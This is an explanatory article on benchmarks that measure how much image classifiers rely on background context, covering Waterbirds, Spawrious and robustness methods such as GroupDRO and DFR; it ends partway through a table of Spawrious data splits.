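# Diffusion-generated image benchmarks with controlled spurious correlations between class and context

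## How a classifier comes to rely on context, and how that is measured

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples, but the labels do not indicate which part of a picture they refer to. If most training pictures of cows show pasture, then pasture predicts the label "cow" nearly as well as the animal does, and the network may well use both. Researchers measure this reliance on context with benchmarks, which are sets of labelled images with a fixed procedure for training and testing. Since 2023, some benchmarks have consisted of images that a text-to-image model generated from written prompts. A prompt can specify the object and its surroundings separately, so experimenters can control how the two are paired, which is rarely possible with existing photographs.

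*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built on dog breeds. Suppose a training set contains two breeds, with 95% of the bulldogs on a beach, 95% of the corgis in snow, and the remaining 5% of each breed in the other place. The breed is the *class*, the label that the classifier must predict. The *context* is everything in the image other than the labelled object, including the background and any co-occurring object, such as a surfboard. All images that share a class and a context form a *group*, so two breeds in two places make four groups. The link between bulldogs and beaches is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the training data but does not define the class and may fail at test time. Its *correlation strength* is how often a class appears with its assigned context in training, here 95%.

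Now test the classifier on 1,000 new pictures with the same mix. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog on a beach | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Bulldog in snow | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| Corgi in snow | 475 | 466 | 98.1% |
| Corgi on a beach | 25 | 14 | 56.0% |
| All images | 1,000 | 960 | 96.0% |

*Average accuracy* is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right, here 96%. *Worst-group accuracy* is its accuracy on the group it classifies worst, here 40%. A classifier that ignored the dog and answered "bulldog" for every beach would still have an average accuracy of 95%, only one point lower, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

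The average also depends on the mix of test images. With equal numbers in each group, the same classifier would average 73%. Published averages are therefore hard to compare. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) weights each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training data, whereas *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) uses plain accuracy over the test set, because some of its test groups never occur in training. Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on the mix, but it can be imprecise because the worst group is often the smallest. With 25 images, a score of 40% has a standard error of about ten percentage points. An image generator can reduce this error by producing more test images for a small group, such as bulldogs in snow.

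### Why ordinary training picks up context

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). The network has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. ERM looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

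This formula does not include groups. A network that has learned only to associate beaches with bulldogs already classifies 95% of the training images correctly, and the exceptions contribute little to the average. This explains why context is useful to the network, but not why a network would rely on context when the dog itself is a more reliable predictor.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They generated images containing a circle and a square, let the colour of each indicate the label, and trained a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) on them. When each colour indicated the correct label 90% of the time, the network favoured the larger shape. When the larger shape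 was four times the size of the other, the network relied on it too heavily even if it was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the object, so the result plausibly carries over to photographs. In separate experiments on abstract data, linear models showed little of this bias, a single nonlinear hidden layer produced it, and greater depth increased it.

Context also tends to come first in time. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Every few epochs they fed it the full image, the bird alone and the background alone, and recorded its output scores. The scores for the background settled much faster than those for the bird. They also derive a condition for this in a simplified model of training.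 Let $\alpha$ be the share of training images that follow the correlation, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the context feature and the object feature. Context dominates early training when

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

At $\alpha = 0.95$ the bracket equals 0.9, so the context feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the object feature. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the bracket is zero and the condition cannot hold. While the condition holds, the expected loss on images that follow the correlation is below $\log 2$, the loss of a coin flip. On exceptions such as bulldogs in snow, it is temporarily above $\log 2$.

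LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied whether a network that learns a shortcut first goes on to learn the true rule. In their two-layer network, the true label depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit is informative alone. A third bit, the shortcut, agrees with the label on most examples. They prove that the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially fast at first. The network then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples contribute little further training signal, and the true rule stays suppressed. As the exceptions, where the shortcut disagrees with the label, become vanishingly rare, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and zero on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the true rule had the shortcut been absent. When the exceptions keep a constant share of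 the data, there is preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. This is a toy network and photographs are messier, but the difference between a few exceptions and practically none also matters for the robustness methods discussed later.

Correlation strength is only one factor in how much a classifier relies on context. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) names two others, how hard the context is to learn and how hard the class is to learn. Both depend on the network. For example, a network that receives only greyscale images cannot exploit a correlation with colour, however strong. Two benchmarks with the same 95% pairing can therefore produce very different scores.

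### When context helps and when it does harm

Using context is often the right thing to do. In the dog example, snow alone favours "corgi" by 19 to 1. If the visible parts of the dog favour "bulldog" by 50 to 1, and the two clues are independent given the breed, the combined odds still favour "bulldog" by about 2.6 to 1. If the dog is half hidden and favours "bulldog" by only 5 to 1, the combined odds favour "corgi" by almost 4 to 1. A classifier that answers "corgi" will be wrong about this bulldog, but following the combined odds produces the fewest errors overall as long as new pictures have the same mix as the training set. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure bias as the trained network's reliance on a correlated feature minus that of a statistically optimal classifier, so not all use of the feature counts as a fault.

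A classifier that relies on context can fail when the mix of classes and contexts changes. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Their example is a network that learns cows from pictures of green pastures and camels from pictures of deserts, and then fails on cows on a sandy beach. Bell and colleagues cite a more serious case, in which chest X-ray classifiers picked up physical features of the scanner and failed to generalize to new hospitals. Lynch and colleagues instead count a context feature as harmful if it can trigger the prediction of a class with no object of that class in the image. By this criterion, snow would not be harmful to a classifier that predicts a breed only when it detects a dog but uses the snow to decide which breed, even though the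 correlation between snow and breed may be spurious.

Benchmarks make reliance on context an error by design, because the experimenter changes the pairing of class and context at test time so that the training correlation no longer predicts the class well. A low score then shows that the classifier used context. Whether using context is a mistake in practice depends on how often the pairing changes where the classifier will be used, which benchmark scores don't measure.

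### What the robustness methods minimize, and what they need

A *robustness method* is a training procedure meant to reduce reliance on spurious correlations. The most direct one replaces the average in the ERM formula with a maximum. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (GroupDRO), in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it, minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

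$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. If the average loss is 2.0 on bulldogs in snow and 0.05 on everything else, the ERM objective is about 0.10 and the GroupDRO objective is 2.0. GroupDRO needs a group label for every training image, so the context must be recorded as well as the class. Training must also be regularized, because a large network can otherwise fit every training image, which brings the loss near zero in all groups and leaves GroupDRO almost no loss to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, Sagawa and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for both ERM and GroupDRO under standard settings. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, GroupDRO rose to 86.7% while ERM fell to 37.8%.

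Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which uses several training environments, meaning batches of data collected under different conditions. It looks for an internal representation of the image for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. If bulldogs are on the beach 95% of the time in one environment and 85% in another, the best weight to put on "beach" differs between the two, so a representation that includes the beach should not meet this requirement. IRM needs no context labels, but it does need environments in which the correlation strength varies. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that IRM with a linear final classifier can miss the invariant predictor, even with unlimited data from infinitely many environments.

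*Correlation alignment* (CORAL) adds a penalty when the network's internal features have different statistics in different environments. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) introduced this penalty to adapt a network from a labelled set of images to an unlabelled one, using the squared difference between the two sets' feature covariance matrices. Later benchmark suites, including *WILDS* (2020), apply it across several training environments and also match the means. CORAL requires each image to be labelled with its environment. It can also suppress useful features. If one environment holds mostly bulldogs and the other mostly corgis, features that describe the dog will differ between them, and CORAL will penalize those differences too.

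*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains only a network's last layer, which turns features into class scores. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network with ERM, then replace its last layer with a new one fitted on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. DFR therefore needs examples that break the correlation, and group labels for that small set.

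DFR is based on the premise that an ERM network has already learned the object but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half, which defined the class. When the digit matched the class in every training image, worst-group accuracy was zero. When it matched in 95% or 99% of them, a new last layer recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained without the digits. With a perfect correlation, the recovery still worked for easier bottom halves, such as other digits, but not for cars and trucks. So the premise often holds, and it fails roughly where LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem suggests it would. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR on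 medical images and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

Most of these methods can do little without counterexamples. If bulldogs appear only on beaches, a classifier cannot learn from the data whether the label refers to the dog or to the beach. When Roder and Schweighofer removed every bird on the "wrong" background from the Waterbirds training set, the scores of GroupDRO, CORAL and DFR all dropped drastically.

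In published comparisons, the same method name can refer to different procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, released DomainBed, a widely used code library whose version of GroupDRO gives extra weight to environments with high error rather than to combinations of class and context. If both environments contain mostly bulldogs on beaches, shifting weight between them does little for bulldogs in snow. Lynch and colleagues used the DomainBed versions, while Roder and Schweighofer used the original algorithm with true groups.

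The other detail is tuning, which means choosing a method's settings, such as the learning rate, by comparing scores. Choosing them by worst-group accuracy on held-out images requires group labels, even for a method that trains without them, and Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually the whole literature relies on such labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks under common tuning rules and found that carefully implemented ERM achieved state-of-the-art performance on all seven of their datasets. This is a good reason to distrust a comparison in which the new method received more tuning than ERM did. It does not show that the specialized methods are useless here, because only one of the seven datasets has a planted spurious correlation.

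### How a text-to-image model draws a picture

Most of the text-to-image models behind these benchmarks are diffusion models. To train one, developers add varying amounts of random noise to a large collection of captioned images and train a network to predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in it, given the prompt, and the program subtracts some of that estimate and repeats, typically for dozens of steps, until a clean image remains. A separate text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that guide each estimate. Many systems, including the Stable Diffusion model that generated the Spawrious images, do this on a compressed version of the image and expand the result into pixels at the end. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so "a corgi on a beach"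 can yield thousands of distinct images. No step checks the result against the prompt. The image reflects what tended to accompany such words in the model's training data, which may include associations that the experimenter did not ask for.

### Two ways to run the experiment

Some benchmarks, including Spawrious and Waterbirds, plant a correlation between class and context in the training data. The experimenter trains a classifier on those images and tests it on images where the correlation is absent or reversed. Because the experimenter sets the correlation's strength, they can vary it while keeping everything else the same, and attribute the change in worst-group accuracy to it. These benchmarks also suit comparisons of robustness methods, since those methods are training procedures. The results show how a network learns under a chosen correlation, often far stronger than those in ordinary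 photographs, and do not measure how much any classifier already in use relies on context.

One way to measure reliance on context is to test an existing classifier on objects in unusual contexts, without planting a new correlation. This includes tests of *zero-shot classification*, in which a pretrained model assigns classes without any training on the benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after retraining only its last layer on ordinary images to fit a coarser list of nine classes. Accuracy was 92% on objects cut out against black and 86% on the same kinds of objects against randomly swapped backgrounds, so a misleading background was worse than none. Retraining the last layer on swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on those images but slightly lowered it on the original photographs, where the background helps.

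When a trained classifier is tested on objects in unusual scenes, the experimenter usually does not know which correlations the training data contained. A drop in accuracy may reflect reliance on context, but it may also occur because the scene hides part of the object, or because a cut-out or generated image looks unlike anything in the training set. Ideally, the images being compared differ only in what surrounds the object. Pasting the object onto a new background achieves this but leaves visible seams and odd lighting. A diffusion model produces a more natural scene but may redraw the object along with the background.

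## Waterbirds: birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds

Waterbirds is the best-known test of whether a classifier relies on backgrounds, and later benchmarks that plant a correlation follow its basic design. For their 2019 paper on GroupDRO, Sagawa and colleagues built it from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with a mask marking the bird's pixels. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a large collection of photographs of locations. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, form the class "waterbird", and all other species form the class "landbird".

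The training set has 4,795 of these composite images, in four groups:

| Class | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

The correlation strength is 95.0% in both classes, since 3,498 out of 3,682 and 1,057 out of 1,113 both come to 0.950. As a correlation coefficient between class and background, it is

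$$\phi = \frac{3498 \cdot 1057 - 184 \cdot 56}{\sqrt{3682 \cdot 1113 \cdot 3554 \cdot 1241}} \approx 0.87$$

where 3,554 and 1,241 are the numbers of land and water backgrounds. With classes of equal size, the same 95% pairing would give 0.90.

A land background is a stronger clue to the bird's class than a water background. In the training set, 98.4% of images with a land background show a landbird, while 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. The land background therefore suggests the wrong class for waterbirds on land, a group with only 56 training images.

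In the test set, half of each class appears on each background, which gives 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds per background. A classifier that used only the background would get half of these images right and score zero on two of the four groups. One that always predicted "landbird" would get 77.8% right.

### Scores with and without the exceptions

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends heavily on training settings. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for GroupDRO, although ERM's average accuracy was 97.3%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, ERM fell to 21.3% and GroupDRO rose to 84.6%. After a single pass through the data, ERM scored 6.7% and GroupDRO 86.0%. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings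 for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. With this tuning, ERM reached 85.5%.

In June 2026, Roder and Schweighofer reran several methods under the same conditions, using a pretrained ResNet-50 and five runs per method. They trained both on all four groups and without the two *minority groups*, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Leaving out the minority groups removed 240 images, or 5% of the training set.

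| Method | Worst group, all groups in training | Worst group, no minority groups | All test images, all groups in training | All test images, no minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% | 93.6% | 68.4% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% | 93.6% | 65.0% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 94.3% | 60.1% |
| Chang et al. | 85.7% | 79.1% | 95.7% | 91.4% |

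Without those 240 images, ERM loses 41.5 points on its worst group and DFR loses 75.6. The first four methods also do worse on the whole test set than a classifier that always predicts "landbird".

Roder and Schweighofer attribute the collapse to the missing counterexamples, whose absence affects each method differently. GroupDRO can only balance landbirds against waterbirds, because the two remaining groups coincide with the two classes. CORAL penalizes the features that distinguish the birds, because every land image now shows a landbird and every water image shows a waterbird. The background now also predicts the class perfectly in DFR's group-balanced set. DFR then does worse than ERM, perhaps because a layer fitted from scratch on such data relies on whichever feature separates the two groups most easily.

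The scores without minority groups might improve with more tuning, since Roder and Schweighofer reused settings they had chosen on the full training set. But tuning can't supply the missing examples.

The method that survives, by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), uses the masks to locate the bird, then creates extra training images by replacing the background in some and erasing the bird in others. When there were no minority groups, Roder and Schweighofer's background-swapping method beat it by 13.1 points.

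### Why researchers wanted a replacement

One complaint about Waterbirds is that it has only two classes. With two classes and two contexts, the correlation can break only when the classes trade backgrounds, and several classes can't share several contexts in a many-to-many correlation. This limit comes from the choice of classes rather than from pasting, since CUB has 200 species and Places has many kinds of scene. Having two classes also makes some scores easier to interpret. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so ERM's 33.4% without minority groups means the background led the classifier to the wrong answer more often than not.

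Another complaint is that the pasting is visible. This could make the task unrepresentative, because a sharp outline may help a network find the bird, while mismatched lighting may make the bird harder to recognize. The hard edge around each bird can't explain why some groups score worse than others, because every image has one. An imperfect mask could also include a strip of the original surroundings, such as water around a swimming duck, which would give a clue to the class on either background.

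Some evidence suggests that lessons from composites carry over to real photographs. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) used pasted birds to train image encoders to ignore backgrounds, then tested them on natural photographs of similar-looking bird species, with a perfect correlation planted in the training photographs. Worst-group accuracy was more than ten points higher than with the same encoders before this treatment. The result concerns one training method, but the network probably learned more from the pasted images than how to recognize the seams around the birds.

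Pasting also has two advantages that are hard to match with image generators. First, the bird's pixels stay the same on any background, so if a classifier's prediction changes when the bird is moved from forest to lake, the background must be responsible. Second, the masks show exactly where the bird is. *AIM* (2025) uses them to measure how much of the evidence behind a network's prediction lies on the bird, which reveals reliance on context even when the prediction is correct.

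The classes are unbalanced too, with 76.8% landbirds, and this raises the question of whether low worst-group scores reflect the background or simply the shortage of waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues tested this by balancing the training data in different ways, without any specialized robustness method:

| Training data | Uses context labels in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (ERM) | No | 85.5% |
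| Classes drawn equally often | No | 86.1% |
| Larger class cut to the size of the smaller | No | 82.4% |
| Groups drawn equally often | Yes | 87.6% |
| All groups cut to the size of the smallest | Yes | 89.1% |
| Unchanged, trained with GroupDRO | Yes | 87.1% |

Balancing the classes barely helped, and cutting the larger class hurt. That cut also reduces the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, removing most of the images in that class that break the link between bird and background. Balancing the groups helped more. In the most extreme version, training on only 56 images per group, 224 in total, still worked at least as well as GroupDRO on the full set. Class imbalance therefore explains little of the problem on Waterbirds, while simply balancing the groups fixes much of it.

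Even the methods in rows marked "No" used group labels for tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across their four datasets, two of which contain text rather than images.

### High scores and generated contexts

The last complaint is that methods have little room left to improve. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% for DFR and 92.3% for DaC, which recombines parts of existing training images. Differences this small are hard to interpret because a score of 93% on a group of 642 test images has a standard error of about one percentage point. Papers usually report the spread over repeated training runs, which doesn't include this error.

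Some of the remaining errors may also be errors in the labels. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that the original script searches for "tern" anywhere in a species name, so it finds "tern" in "Western" and labels the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. Matching whole words leaves 2,483 waterbirds in the full dataset, which is 180 fewer (about 7% of the class) than the published total of 2,663. If these images are spread evenly, a classifier that identified every bird correctly and ignored the background would score about 93% on waterbirds on land. A network can score higher by learning the wrong labels from the training set, where the same species appear, but the labeling problem is another reason not to read much into differences near 93%.

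Since 2025, several groups have used image generators or new composites to supply the missing combinations of bird and background. Their headline scores are close to those of the best earlier methods:

| Method | What changes in the images | Worst group, ERM baseline | Worst group, method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Driven Balancing (DDB) | Bird redrawn, background kept | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Generative randomization | Background redrawn, bird kept | 70.8% | 92.5% |
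| SAGE | Whole image generated | 73.2% | 89.5% |
| Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), CLIP | Bird pasted onto random backgrounds | 72.6% | 92.1% |
| BAP, SigLIP 2 | Bird pasted onto random backgrounds | 70.3% | 93.2% |

*DDB* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) keeps the background and replaces the bird. The system first learns a new word for each class. The generator Stable Diffusion then uses these words to draw a bird of the other class inside the masked area, so a landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest. A filter uses an ERM classifier's response to remove images where the change seems to have failed. It discarded 924 of about 2,400 generated images. Without the filter, the score was 91.3%.

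The 93.0% score comes from a version that learned each new word from 30 example images. With 0, 10, 20 or 40 examples, the scores ranged from 88.9% to 90.5%. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) lists DDB at 88.4%. The method's typical score may be closer to 90%.

Yadav and colleagues instead keep the bird and use a generator to fill in four new backgrounds for each training image: an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. The network first learns to give the same bird similar internal features on different backgrounds, then trains with GroupDRO. Without the first step, the score falls from 92.5% to 89.6%. Ordinary GroupDRO, with no generated images, scores 91.6% in the same comparison, so the generated backgrounds seem to add little on their own. Removing a schedule that makes early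 layers learn more slowly than later ones causes the largest drop, to 85.8%.

SAGE, by Luo and colleagues, scores lower but uses no group labels, even for validation. They cluster each class's training images by appearance, adapt Stable Diffusion to generate images like those in each cluster, and generate more images for the rare clusters. They also generate a balanced set and use it to refit the classifier's last layer, as in DFR. The gain on Waterbirds is under one point over the best earlier method in their comparison that used no group labels, which scored 88.7%. The clusters only approximate the groups, and a rare cluster may reflect an unusual pose or lighting rather than an unusual background.

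The most informative of these results concerns training sets in which every bird appears on its matching background. Zaazou and Thomas use the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models trained on pairs of images and captions. They paste each bird onto many random backgrounds and average the encoder's outputs, which mostly cancels the influence of any particular background. They then train the encoder to produce this average for the bird on any background, and fit a linear classifier on Waterbirds. When they raised the correlation strength in the Waterbirds training set from 95% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 91.8% with CLIP and from 93.2% to 92.7% with SigLIP 2. With the original CLIP encoder, it fell from 61.6% to 24.5%.

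Random backgrounds alone account for part of BAP's gain. A control network trained on the same composites in the ordinary way, with class labels, scored 71.4% with CLIP at 100% correlation, far above the untreated encoder but 20 points below BAP. The composites place waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so they supply the counterexamples that the Waterbirds training set lacks. Making them requires knowing where the bird is, though not very precisely. In a separate test with CLIP, worst-group accuracy was 91.6% with exact masks and 82.5% with rectangles drawn around the birds.

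### Does Waterbirds rank methods correctly?

A clear ranking of methods on Waterbirds may not hold on other benchmarks. Bell and colleagues compared published worst-group accuracies and found that DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in contexts such as grass, rock and water. Across all methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. The scores varied about as much on one benchmark as on the other, so limited room for improvement on Waterbirds doesn't explain the negative correlation.

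Bell and colleagues set three tests for deciding which benchmarks to trust. The first, *ERM failure*, requires that ordinary training (ERM) does much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, which is 12.7 points on Waterbirds but only 0.7 on ImageNetBG, a set of photographs in which class and background are supposed to be correlated. The second, *discriminative power*, requires that different methods get different worst-group accuracies. Across 22 methods, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy is 5.3 points on Waterbirds, 13.9 on CelebA and 2.2 on ImageNetBG. Waterbirds passes, though the methods' scores are fairly close together.

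The remaining test, *convergent validity*, requires that benchmarks which measure similar things rank methods similarly. This needs a measure of what a benchmark tests, and Bell and colleagues propose a statistic $K$ for how much of the task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

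Here $X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ are the images and correct labels of the worst test group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained with ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with each image weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, which makes the correlation less useful. $K$ is zero if reweighting makes no difference, and large if the reweighted network gives the correct labels a much higher probability than the ERM network does, in which case the correlation is a major source of difficulty. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds, 2.39 for CelebA and −0.47 for NICO++.

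Waterbirds is generated by a script, so Bell and colleagues could alter it to check that $K$ behaves as it should. $K$ rose as they raised the correlation strength. It fell when they added noise to the background, which makes the background less useful, and rose when they added noise to the bird, which makes a model more likely to rely on the background. Mutual information, a common measure of how strongly class and context go together, changed with correlation strength but not with noise in the images. $K$ depends on accurate context labels and became less sensitive as Bell and colleagues flipped more of them at random.

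Bell and colleagues also built a copy called Citybirds, using the same script and group sizes but with urban and rural scenes instead of water and land. Changing the scenery should not change what the benchmark measures, and Citybirds also had a $K$ of 1.32. However, the best method may differ even between near-identical benchmarks. In their own runs, LISA, which blends pairs of training images, did best on Waterbirds with 87.0%, while simple group reweighting did best on Citybirds with 90.5%.

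To test convergent validity, Bell and colleagues checked whether two benchmarks rank methods less similarly the further apart their values of $K$ are. This relationship was strongest for Waterbirds and Citybirds. That may be partly because each has a near-copy in the comparison, with the same $K$ and probably similar rankings. The result still helps explain the conflict with NICO++. Reweighting doesn't help the worst group on NICO++, so the difficulty there seems to have another source, perhaps objects that are hard to recognize. A method can therefore reduce reliance on backgrounds and still do badly on NICO++. Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of the target dataset. This improved the choice on five of eight datasets, usually by a small margin.

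Bell and colleagues did not test Spawrious, so its $K$ and its agreement with other benchmarks are unknown. The formula also does not apply directly to Spawrious, because reweighting can only help a group that has training images, and some groups in the Spawrious test sets have none.

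## Spawrious: how the dataset and its correlations are built

Lynch and colleagues built Spawrious to address the main criticisms of Waterbirds. It has four classes instead of two, and its images are generated as whole scenes instead of made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. It also adds many-to-many correlations between classes and backgrounds.

Lynch and colleagues set six aims for the benchmark. The images should look like photographs, because standard networks handle cartoons and sketches badly for reasons unrelated to context. The benchmark should have more than two classes, so that random guesses are right less often. The classes should resemble each other while the images within a class vary widely, which keeps the task from being trivial. Backgrounds should be detailed scenes rather than flat colours or blank areas. The training data should come from more than one environment, as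 IRM and CORAL require. The benchmark should also have several levels of difficulty, so that researchers can judge whether a method that needs more computing also handles harder problems.

The classes are bulldog, corgi, dachshund and Labrador. The backgrounds are beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow, which makes 24 groups. Lynch and colleagues chose dogs because breeds are easy to confuse. Classifiers are less accurate on ImageWoof, a subset of ImageNet that contains only dog breeds, than on Imagenette, a subset of easily recognized objects. Every breed has the same number of images, so Spawrious doesn't have the class imbalance that complicates Waterbirds.

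### From prompt to image

Each image is generated from a text prompt, which a script produces by filling in a template. The variable part is "one [fur] [animal] [pose] [location], [time of day]", followed by a fixed list of style words that includes "hyperrealistic", "cinematic lighting" and "close up".

| Slot | Values |
|---|---|
| Fur | black, brown, white, or empty |
| Animal | one of the four breeds |
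| Pose | sitting, running, or empty |
| Location | one of the six backgrounds |
| Time of day | pale sunrise, sunset, rainy day, foggy day, bright sunny day (listed twice) |

Fur colour, pose and time of day combine to give 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 prompts, a third of them sunny, and every pair of breed and background uses the same 72. In the prompts, at least, these attributes are therefore unrelated to breed or background, a balance that would be hard to find in existing photographs.

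The location slot in Spawrious prompts can include objects as well as scenery, so both are part of the context. The desert has cactuses, the snowy landscape has a cabin and a snowball, the beach has a pier, and "dirt" stands for a park with puddles and bushes. The beach phrase also has the dog playing fetch, so some prompts describe a dog that is sitting and playing fetch at once. The dog's pose may therefore depend on the background.

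Stable Diffusion v1.4 then generates the image. The script that Lynch and colleagues released uses 100 denoising steps and produces four images at a time. A negative prompt lists what to avoid, such as people, cartoons, extra limbs and multiple subjects.

Lynch and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion sometimes ignored part of the prompt and drew a scene with no dog in it. To catch these cases, their script uses a captioning model, ViT-GPT2, to write a short description of each image, then looks for the exact word "dog" in it. If any of the four descriptions lacks the word, the script discards all four images and tries again. It does the same if Stable Diffusion's built-in filter flags an image as unsuitable for general viewing. The caption check doesn't confirm the breed or the background.

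The result is two sets of images, each with 3,168 images per group:

$$2 \text{ sets} \times 4 \text{ breeds} \times 6 \text{ backgrounds} \times 3168 = 152{,}064$$

If all 72 prompts contributed equally, each would account for 44 of the 3,168 images in a set, and those 44 would differ only in their starting noise.

The pipeline loses a useful property of Waterbirds, because the same dog never appears on two backgrounds and the released images have no separate layers for dog and scene. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to recover pairs of images that show the same dog on different backgrounds. One model finds the dog and another outlines it. The method then removes the dog from a second image with a different background and fills the gap, with three attempts per image and a check for leftover traces of the animal. Finally, the original dog is pasted onto the new scene with its pixels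 unchanged, which reintroduces the pasting that generated images were supposed to avoid.

### One-to-one correlations

In a one-to-one split, each breed has its own background in training. Lynch and colleagues define this kind of correlation formally. Let $Y$ be the class and $S$ the background, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For some pairs of background $s_i$ and class $c_j$,

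$$\text{corr}_{\text{train}}(\mathbb{1}[S = s_i], \mathbb{1}[Y = c_j]) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{corr}_{\text{test}}(\mathbb{1}[S = s_i], \mathbb{1}[Y = c_j]) < 0$$

The definition sets no minimum strength for the correlation, but it requires the correlation to change sign. Strictly speaking, Waterbirds doesn't meet this requirement, because bird and background are uncorrelated in its test set. Lynch and colleagues still list it among the one-to-one benchmarks.

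Spawrious has three one-to-one splits. Each cell in the table below lists, in order, a breed's training background, its test background, and the breed that had that test background in training.

| Breed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | desert → dirt (Labrador) | mountain → jungle (corgi) | jungle → mountain (dachshund) |
| Dachshund | jungle → snow (corgi) | beach → dirt (Labrador) | mountain → snow (Labrador) |
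| Labrador | dirt → desert (bulldog) | dirt → beach (dachshund) | snow → desert (corgi) |
| Corgi | snow → jungle (dachshund) | jungle → snow (none) | desert → jungle (bulldog) |
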